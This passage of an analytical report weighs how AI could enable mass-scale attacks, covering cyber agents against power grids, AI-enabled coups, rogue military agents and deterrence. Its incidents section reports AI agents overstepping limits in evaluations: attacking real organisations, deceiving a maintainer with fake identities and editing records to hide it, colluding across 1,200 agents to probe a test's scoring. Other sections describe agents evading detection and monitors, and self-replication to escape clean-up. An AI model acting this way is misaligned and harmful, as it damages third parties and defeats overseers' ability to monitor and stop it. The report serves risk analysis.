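These attacks support the view that, for now, AI mainly increases the volume of attacks. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise forecasts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals. Basic precautions still work against such attacks. But volume is *N* in the formula for expected harm, and *N* is the only quantity in the formula that could grow a thousandfold.

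### From one network to many utilities

An attacker could afford to use AI against a whole country's utilities. Running GPT-6.2 Astra against 70 networks like Zero Energy would cost less than $12,000. The runs could happen at the same time, so most would finish within a day or so. Human specialists would need months and would have to be trained first. Whether the attack worked would depend on how much real utilities differ from the range.

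The largest unknown is how easily defenders would notice the agents. In the earlier example of an attack on 70 sites, each site had a 2% chance of exposing the plan, so the plan had a 24% chance of staying hidden. AI might reduce the risk per site, because an agent that finishes in a day gives defenders less time to notice it than they had with the hackers who spent six months inside Ukrainian companies. If the risk fell to 0.2% per site, the chance of staying hidden would rise to 87%. But an agent that tries thousands of things quickly may also set off more alarms. If the risk rose to 10% per site, the chance of staying hidden would be less than one in a thousand.

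The tests on the ranges don't show whether defenders would catch an agent, because nobody was responding to the alarms. There is some evidence that agents can avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 tasks at least once in an Irregular test set that includes tasks in avoiding detection. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that agents can already scout a network without necessarily triggering alerts. But copies of the same agent are likely to leave similar traces, so a utility that catches one could help other utilities find the copies in their own networks.

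Coordination, which GovAI considers the bottleneck, is also untested. AISI's agents each attacked one network and stopped when they reached the goal. None of them had to wait for agents at other sites, adjust the plan when some intrusions failed or keep going while engineers restored the power. Agents trying to start a cascade would also need data on power flows, which change from hour to hour.

A single city is an easier target than a country because attackers may need to break into only one or a few companies. AI can probably already do much of the work of attacking a utility with weak security, and state hackers could do the rest. The US Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents would do even more of that work. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. That is a reasonable expectation for a blackout lasting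 hours, but the public tests give no good basis for predicting when AI could cause one lasting weeks across a country.

A more informative range would contain several utilities connected to a simulated grid, with engineers who resist the attack and try to restore power. In May AISI said it was working on adding active defences to its ranges. Until evaluators run such a test, every organisation would be sensible to follow the NCSC's advice in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* and reconsider its risks now. Utilities that waited for proof that AI can black out a region would have no time to replace their equipment.

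## Who would hold the power: a state, a faction or nobody

Either somebody orders a catastrophic attack or a system starts it without an order, and the fourth premise allows for both. A state might exploit a lead over its rivals, or a small group might take over the state. The weapons might become cheap enough for weak states and terrorists. A military AI agent might also exceed its orders when nobody can stop it.

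### A lead of a few months

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, the dominance camp expects the first builder of vastly superhuman AI to gain this advantage in two steps. First, once AI does most AI research, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's. Second, the leader has those systems design and run weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation or missile defences that cancel out its nuclear deterrent. The leader could then force every other country to end its AI programme. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a few months might be enough, because AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in that time.

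Whether a short lead grows depends on the exponent *a* in the formula for the growth of capability. Suppose two countries follow the same curve four months apart. If *a* is one and capability doubles every four months, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower. If *a* is two, the leader's curve reaches infinity on a definite date and the follower's four months later. The leader is 1.3 times as capable a year before its date, twice as capable four months before, five times one month before and about 41 times three days before. The argument therefore holds only if *a* is above one, which nobody has shown.

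Even then, the follower reaches each level just four months after the leader. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that the leader could turn better AI into victory within those months. In the earlier example of a new weapon, testing and production took eight of the ten years. Automated factories might build more factories, but if their number doubled every year, four months would add only 26%. A state with a short lead would have to rely mainly on what it already owned, such as computers for launching cyberattacks and drones that can run new software.

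Nuclear retaliation is a further obstacle. If 300 of a rival's warheads survived a first strike, a defence that stopped 99% of them would let three through on average. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, it would need to stop each one with a probability of about 99.965%, and no country can rehearse against a full attack. Hacking the rival's command network might not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines, for example, carry a handwritten letter from the prime minister with orders in case an attack has destroyed the government. Aschenbrenner argues that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, but the leader in AI would need time to build the factories.

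Rivals may also be too close behind. Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Such figures can exaggerate how much Chinese models have caught up, since gaps shrink when every model nears the top of a test. But the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking also suggests a close race. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams that succeed at random times within a year, which puts the first two only eight or nine hours apart on average. Few organisations could compete at that level, though, and with five teams over two years the average gap is four months.

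Defenders of the argument can reply that companies keep their best models private, so comparisons of published models may understate the lead. They can add that a leader could use its first months to lengthen the lead, for instance by wiping rivals' research data or planting errors in their code. Such sabotage would make a lasting lead more plausible, but the leader would have to attack a nuclear power before it could win a war. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that the country falling behind might also strike first, because its position will only get worse.

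### Seizing power with few soldiers

Amadori and colleagues add that the state winning the race might not remain stable itself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that would-be dictators have always needed many people, above all soldiers, to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need.

Soldiers have often stopped coups by refusing to take part. In 1961, four French generals seized Algiers, but many conscripts heard President de Gaulle on their transistor radios and would not follow the generals. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. The need for helpers also makes a plot hard to hide. If each plotter has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, a plot with 100 people has a 37% chance of staying secret, while a plot with five has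 a 95% chance.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways AI could replace those helpers. A head of state or commander could openly deploy systems built to follow one person's orders, even illegal ones. An engineer or company executive could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and that model might pass the loyalty on if it helped train its successors. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better at planning, hacking and designing weapons than anything their opponents can use.

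Armed forces do not yet have nearly enough autonomous machines for this. Drones still need ground crews, who could refuse to help. Taking the capital is also easier than running the country. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, but a general strike shut the city down, civil servants would not carry out the new government's orders, and the putsch was over in less than a week.

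However, AI that did the civil servants' work would weaken that check too, and armies are already giving office work to AI much faster than they are buying robots. A coup may not need a large robot force. Many soldiers wait to see which side is winning, so a few thousand machines around the capital might persuade the rest of the army to stay in its barracks. A president who holds office lawfully needs even less force, because most officials will obey orders until they are sure the orders are illegal.

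Existing safeguards mainly concern the supplier. NSPM-11's ban on unapproved changes by companies makes it harder for an executive to add a hidden loyalty later, but it does little against a president or commander who gives an illegal order. Tests before release may also miss a loyalty trained into the model from the start. Anthropic (2026) admits that its own tests did not reveal how recklessly one of its models would behave, even though nobody had tried to hide that flaw.

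### When the means become cheap

If a lead in AI lasts only months, one state is less likely to dominate the world, but many more people will soon have the same abilities. The danger then comes from whoever is most willing to use those abilities.

How much cheaper AI makes a weapon depends on how much of its cost is expertise. If AI makes expertise free, the weapon's price falls by 90% when expertise is 90% of the cost, but by only 10% when it is 10%. Malware is nearer the first case. Nuclear weapons are nearer the second, because even a perfect design is useless without enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce.

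The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much expertise can matter. It had a lot of money and several trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s failed because of technical mistakes. In 1995 it released impure nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. The attack injured thousands and killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than the cult had hoped to kill. AI that corrected such mistakes would make a group like this more dangerous, although the group would still have to obtain and handle the materials without being caught.

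Software has already spread from a rich state to weaker ones. In April 2017, a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had taken from the US National Security Agency. Within three months, two destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, had used them. The United States blames WannaCry on North Korea. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) puts the combined damage at more than $14 billion. It warns that anyone who obtained the weights of a military hacking agent could rebuild the agent without the rest of the original system.

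A group that has a tool may still be unable to cause a catastrophe with it. Microsoft had released a fix for the main flaw a month before the leak, so prompt updates would have prevented much of the damage. Cheap drones do not yet give small groups the power of an army, because few could afford a fleet large enough for a massacre.

The case for worrying anyway is that falling prices could greatly increase the number of owners. If a capability costs $100 million today and its price halves every year, it will cost $1 million in less than seven years. Governments can watch and threaten a handful of owners, but not thousands. Defences also become cheaper, so the outcome depends partly on whether slow organisations such as small utilities adopt them before they are attacked. The danger is therefore greatest from software attacks on badly protected targets and much smaller from weapons that need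 a factory.

### Software that needs no fuel

The last possibility is that nobody chooses the catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar think this would most plausibly happen through an autonomous agent that carries out cyberattacks for a military. Such an agent does not need to be superintelligent, and it avoids the limits on physical weapons. They think two groups of researchers have overlooked this risk. AI safety researchers describe loss of control vaguely and usually assume a superintelligence, while military ethicists concentrate on physical weapons such as armed drones.

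A rogue drone can fly only until its battery runs out, and a rogue tank soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs. Dubber and Lazar compare such a failure to an industrial accident. Software, however, runs on other people's computers and electricity and can copy itself, so defenders would have to find every copy. The software's makers might design it to spread, or it might start copying itself because that helped it complete its task.

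Large models are too big for most computers, so Dubber and Lazar expect an agent to split its weights among many machines, with several copies of each piece. They think the network could then repair itself by copying lost pieces to new machines. But splitting a model makes it fragile, because it needs every piece. Suppose it has 100 pieces, each stored on three machines, and defenders clean 90% of the machines at once. Each piece has a 27% chance of surviving somewhere, and the chance that all 100 survive is practically zero. For an even chance of keeping them all, the agent would need each piece on 48 machines, or 4,800 machines in total. If it could instead put whole copies on 300 machines, about 30 would survive the same clean-up, and one would be enough.

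A model scattered across many machines would also be slow. If each token has to pass through 20 machines and each transfer takes 50 milliseconds, the model produces one token a second, and a million tokens take almost twelve days. Dubber and Lazar accept that delays and limited bandwidth would make the agent slower and easier to notice, but they think a rich state could solve these engineering problems within a few years.

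Moving the model might also reveal it. Copying Kimi K3.1 Pro's three terabytes would take nearly seven hours at one gigabit per second. In reply, Dubber and Lazar list four data thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left large organisations without being detected in time. They also expect a well-designed agent to put the full model only where there is spare computing power and small programs elsewhere. This is a good answer for badly monitored networks, but the few places with enough chips to run a whole frontier model are mostly large data centres, whose owners have strong reason to watch for unauthorised use.

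### An automatic retaliator

Governments might build such agents to deter attacks. Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand", named after Cold War plans for machines that would fire nuclear missiles if an attack killed the country's leaders. The cyber version would wait inside an enemy's power, water and fuel systems and attack if it lost contact with its own government. This might appeal especially to small countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons. A country might also deploy its agent before testing it properly, for fear that a rival would deploy one first.

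Cyber weapons make poor deterrents, however. A deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it. A government can parade missiles through its capital, but if it reveals how its software gets into a power grid, the grid's owners will fix the vulnerability. It could prove its ability by blacking out a small town, but that might start the war it wants to prevent. An enemy that doubted the threat might attack anyway, and the agent would then do enormous damage without having prevented the attack.

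A dead hand also has to distinguish a destroyed government from a broken connection. If five countries own such systems and each has a 1% chance per year of a false alarm, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 40%. Requiring a second sign of attack would reduce that risk but make the system less likely to respond to a real attack.

### Agents that attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported that AI agents had attacked real targets that nobody had told them to attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's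 GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July. They stopped all the runs within an hour and have found no evidence of real-world harm.

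AISI blames several things, including its own choice to allow internet access without live monitoring. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that agents could only solve the task by going outside the permitted area. But other agents had everything they needed to solve it properly and still went outside. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, or explicitly told them not to.

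On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins by the company's own models. The company later found a fourth, from January. In all four, a model was looking for a hidden piece of data in a hacking exercise. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's systems but stopped when it recognised that they were real. In the January case, an early version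 of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon the exercise.

In July, Anthropic regarded the break-ins mainly as operational failures, because the models had kept writing that the internet was simulated. In September, it changed its judgement and named two faults in the models. One was "biased reasoning", which meant explaining away evidence that the targets were real. The other was "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm to finish the task.

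The change rested partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at chosen points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real led the model to mention possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. The research model's decision to stop may have been chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

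Anthropic also built a simulated exercise to provoke such behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, so better training seems to help. The company now thinks Mythos 5's training should have included some exercises it left out, which reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. More worryingly, one of its monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the PyPI case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning from the monitor, the figure rose to about 50%.

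Anthropic found no coordination in its incidents, each of which involved a single agent or separate runs, but agents at OpenAI did work together. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that the agents were trying to find out how a hacking test calculated their scores. One of AISI's agents posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind.

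### Exceeding a target and escaping control

These incidents confirm part of Dubber and Lazar's forecast. In 2025 they thought AI could already support most stages of a cyberattack but was weakest at the last, in which an agent has to decide for itself how to achieve its goal on a messy real network. Agents have since completed whole attacks on cyber ranges and, in Anthropic's incidents, worked for 10 to 34 hours and entered real systems without human help. The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE plan shows that at least one military wants such agents.

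The forecasts about survival remain unconfirmed. Neither AISI nor Anthropic describes an agent that copied its own weights to another computer, split itself across several machines or kept running after its operators ended the test. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their closed environment. Every agent depended on chips that its operators could switch off.

Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and the operators cannot promptly stop it. The incidents are good evidence only for the first part. AISI needed less than an hour to stop the system once it had noticed the problem. But an off switch is of little use until operators notice a problem, which took up to three days at AISI. Anthropic discovered the January break-in only in August.

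We also cannot tell from the tests how often this would happen in military use. Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, and at that rate ten runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one. But the runs were not fully independent, the task was unusually frustrating and the filters were off. Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious as the four. Most of those models probably had no way to reach outside systems, so the search does not give a reliable rate either.

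Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish severe disruption from a permanent loss of human control and argue that each step between them needs separate evidence. For the PyPI case to become a lasting danger, an agent would have to obtain its own computing power, survive repeated clean-ups and keep attacking. None of the incidents provides evidence of these steps.

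A military agent would still be harder to stop than the ones in the tests. AISI could see its agents' activity and cut their connections. An agent inside an enemy's air-gapped network may have no link to its operators, who will have designed it to avoid detection. If it mistakes a hospital's generator for a military one, as Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one, there may be no way to stop it. The harm could be serious even if the agent never leaves that network.

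### Whether self-improving AI becomes military AI

Turchin and Denkenberger predict a more lasting problem. They argue that an AI with goals that have no limits in space or time will have a reason to defeat everyone who might interfere, including its makers, governments and rival AIs, so it will build weapons even if its final goal is to help people. They also expect armed forces to hand more of their work to AI. The two trends merge because an AI that rebels early has to escape and improve itself at the same time, whereas one that works with its owners gets their help. The owners most interested in power over others are likely to be military, so military projects would pull ahead.

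Armed forces have adopted AI, but private companies still build the most capable models. Turchin and Denkenberger noticed that companies were leading at the time. They suggested that governments might take over civilian research once its military value became clear, as the United States did with nuclear physics in the Manhattan Project, but this has not happened.

The argument depends heavily on unbounded goals. An agent assigned to find one piece of data has no use for world power once it has the data. It might still gather resources endlessly to make success slightly more certain, but a small penalty for effort removes that incentive. If success is worth 1 and more resources would raise its probability from 99% to 99.9%, the gain is 0.009, so a penalty of 0.01 would stop the agent. The incidents of 2026 are consistent with this. Anthropic found no sign that the agents had goals beyond the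 assigned task, although they did great harm to the interests of others in pursuing it.

Turchin and Denkenberger try to extend their argument to AIs without unbounded goals. They argue that any AI competing for world power must temporarily adopt military goals or lose to one that has. This applies only to AIs that are competing. An AI with a limited task loses nothing by staying out, and its owners can switch it off when the task is done. The extension therefore works only if somebody has already built a system that seeks power without limit, or if governments make their systems compete.

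AI systems with limited goals can still cause a war together. Turchin and Denkenberger compare such a war to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped wipe almost $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. Most of the value soon returned. The rules of one futures exchange triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading, which helped stop the fall. Two countries whose AI agents respond to each other's cyberattacks have no authority above them that could impose such a pause.

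Governments may also supply the unbounded goal themselves. An order to "keep every rival from overtaking us" has no end point, unlike "find this file by Friday". Designers of cyber weapons have set limits before. Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and then infected tens of thousands of computers that were not its target. Its makers had programmed it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. A similar expiry date would limit the harm from most military agents that went wrong, but a system built to retaliate automatically can't expire early, because it may have to wait decades.

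## Deterrence, law and company limits

The argument's fifth premise is that deterrence, law and other restraints would not prevent mass-scale attacks. Some restraint clearly exists, because several states can probably black out part of a foreign city but have almost never done so outside war. It is less clear that their reasons for holding back would apply to weapons that are cheap, hard to trace or able to act without orders.

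### Why states rarely attack grids in peacetime

Deterrence works if an attacker expects to lose more from retaliation than it gains from the attack. Let *G* be the gain, *R* the loss from retaliation, and *q* the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates. The attacker is deterred if *q* × *R* is greater than *G*. If *R* is ten times *G*, any *q* above 10% is enough to deter the attack. Governments try to make *R* look large. In 2018 the United States said it might consider a nuclear response to a devastating attack on civilian infrastructure. A year later the *New York Times* reported that American hackers had placed malware in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning.

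GovAI thinks fear of retaliation holds back the most capable states, and the record is consistent with this. Russia blacked out parts of Ukraine, which it was already fighting, while China's Volt Typhoon hackers gained access to American networks without cutting the power. But China may also be holding back because it sells a great deal to the United States, and because hackers usually lose their access once they use it, so it makes sense to save it for a war. The attacks on Polish energy sites and a small British power plant suggest that some governments will take the risk when the target is minor and they expect little punishment.

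AI could lower *q* by making attackers harder to identify. US prosecutors took almost five years to charge Russian officers over the 2015 blackout. Investigators identify hackers partly by their habits, such as reused code, favourite servers and working hours. An agent that writes new tools for each target, as the models did on Zero Energy, leaves fewer such patterns, and the traces of a model that anyone can download don't show who used it. If *q* fell from 50% to 5% while the losses from retaliation stayed at ten times the gain from the attack, the attacker could expect to gain more than it lost. *q* may not fall that far, since intelligence agencies also have spies and intercepted calls.

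Deterrence also assumes that somebody weighs the consequences before attacking. If an agent exceeds its orders and attacks, no government has done so, and the victim may retaliate against one that never chose to attack. Threats can still influence the decision to deploy such an agent, especially if states announce that they will hold its owner responsible for whatever it does. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear-risk centres to ask each other about suspicious cyber incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours on Zero Energy, which is long enough for governments to contact each other if somebody notices the intrusion, but two systems that retaliate automatically would leave no time for that.

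Threats from other countries protect people least when their own government wants to kill them. During the Rwandan genocide, the UN Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force from about 2,500 to 270.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply deterrence to the development of AI as well as its use. They worry about a state that seeks a decisive strategic advantage through recursive self-improvement. Such a state could come to dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone, so its rivals have good reason to sabotage the project before it finishes. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

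The possible attacks escalate from espionage to hidden sabotage, such as corrupting the training data so that the new model performs poorly. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may blame bad luck. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or nearby power plants, then missile strikes, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. The strategy is meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, but it could cause blackouts, so the paper recommends building data centres far from cities to limit the harm.

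MAIM requires data centres to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that they will, because building one underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They suggest that states formally agree not to build them underground, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Each side also has to know what would provoke the other and how far the other would go in response. MAIM also depends on keeping large numbers of chips away from terrorists and rogue states, since threats may not restrain them. States also need a way to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. The paper proposes inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a data centre's code and report only whether it breaks the rules.

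Critics doubt that states can see enough of what their rivals are doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres can miss a breakthrough in algorithms, and that a state might attack a harmless project by mistake. Such mistakes could be common. Suppose that one of 20 large projects is a bid for dominance, and that spies recognise it 90% of the time but wrongly suspect each of the others 10% of the time. On average, they would suspect 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones. If a state sabotaged every project it suspected, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

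*Refining MAIM* (David Abecassis, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) argues for drawing the line before recursive self-improvement starts, because by then it may be too late to act. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power only has to be able to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM may require a state to strike first and keep striking. Hendrycks and colleagues give Stuxnet as a model for covert sabotage, but Stuxnet destroyed only about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them and installed thousands more.

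Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness about where the lines are and that the alternatives are worse. According to the original paper, a single unknown flaw in researchers' phones or messaging software would let spies see what most companies are doing. That is probably true, and it makes espionage easier than Arnold suggests. But there is little sign that anyone is deterred. OpenAI has publicly set March 2028 as its target for an automated researcher, a date it would have reason to hide if it expected sabotage. MAIM would also restrain only bids for dominance, since no state is likely to bomb a data centre to stop an army from buying drones or a hacking agent like ECHOTRIBBLE.

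### What the law of war requires

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A 1977 treaty, which most states but not the United States have joined, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

A system that picks people can easily break these rules. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets among ten million people, 91% of the people the classifier flags are innocent, so a flag alone can't justify an attack. Where a flag is right 93% of the time, it is less clear whether it would be enough, because the law sets no permitted error rate. But an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that the target is a man, as +972 Magazine's sources described, has not done everything feasible to verify the target.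 If the system selects civilians by ethnicity, attacking them is a crime, and better accuracy makes that crime easier to carry out.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule has no formula, and a commander has to judge each case. According to +972 Magazine, Israeli officers could accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant. A standing allowance like that is hard to reconcile with the rule, because the advantage of killing a junior militant varies and is often small.

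A power station that supplies an army can be a lawful target even if civilians also use it. In May 1999 NATO aircraft dropped carbon fibres that short-circuited power lines and blacked out about 70% of Serbia, mostly for less than a day. A cyberattack that opened breakers might be easier to defend legally than a bomb, because crews can close them again. But the attacker must also consider foreseeable effects on hospitals and water supplies, and an AI agent cannot do this if it cannot predict how outages will spread. It would be very hard to justify leaving 100 million people without power for a week. Some governments think that switching off equipment does not count as an "attack", in which case these rules would not fully apply, but the Red Cross disagrees.

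Courts act slowly. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over strikes on Ukraine's power system. Russia has not handed them over, and its strikes have continued. The law probably prevents more harm inside armed forces, where legal advisers reject targets and officers refuse orders. Automation takes some of those people out of the process. It also makes prosecution harder, because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge, and a commander may have neither when an AI agent makes a mistake.

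### Rules governments set for themselves

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires designs to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the need is urgent. The directive excludes cyber weapons, so it would not cover ECHOTRIBBLE. NSPM-11 ordered a revision by early September 2026, and the Pentagon can change the revised text again without a vote in Congress.

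The European Union's AI Act has a larger gap. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe still has to follow the Act's rules for such models, but if an army builds that model into a targeting system, the Act does not cover that system. A system that both soldiers and police use is still covered for its police work.

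### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which produced a ban on blinding lasers in 1995. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty by 2026. They repeated the call in August 2026, warning that machines would soon choose human targets, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

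The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

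A group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Three days later, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

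AI can advance a lot in two years. If AISI's time horizon for hacking keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will be about 40 times as long by the end of 2028. The talks also concern lethal weapons, so any agreement would probably not cover software that attacks a power grid.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The landmine treaty has more than 160 members and has greatly reduced the trade in mines, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore keep these weapons out of many arsenals in peacetime but lose members when the danger of war increased.

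### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies can refuse to let armed forces use their models for certain purposes. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed contracts worth up to $200 million each to build military prototypes, according to contract papers published by The Intercept (2026). By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations but still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

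The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans.

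NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say in the matter. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat the company as a danger to national security by declaring it a risk to the military's supply chain. He might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.

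Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

On 27 August a judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and struck down one designation and the wider bans, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the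 case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

The San Francisco court found that Anthropic cannot alter or switch off a model once the military has it, or see what users ask it. A model might still refuse a task because of its training, but the Pentagon can test for that before using the model. Anthropic's limits were weak because they were promises in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them or directly seeing a violation.

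The best case for the Pentagon is about democratic accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier's conditions create a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which the San Francisco court agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to bar the company from selling to anyone who works for the military.

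### Other suppliers' terms

The Pentagon had many other suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks in March. By May, eight technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, had agreed to provide AI for "lawful operational use" (South China Morning Post's *US Pentagon signs AI deals with Google, Nvidia and SpaceX*). One supplier said its contract required human oversight in certain situations (San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*).

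Google and OpenAI say they also oppose using their AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But critics quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) say these commitments rest on contract language that isn't legally binding. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* points out that a promise to follow the law means little if the law has wide loopholes and the Pentagon can rewrite many of the rules, as it can with Directive 3000.09.

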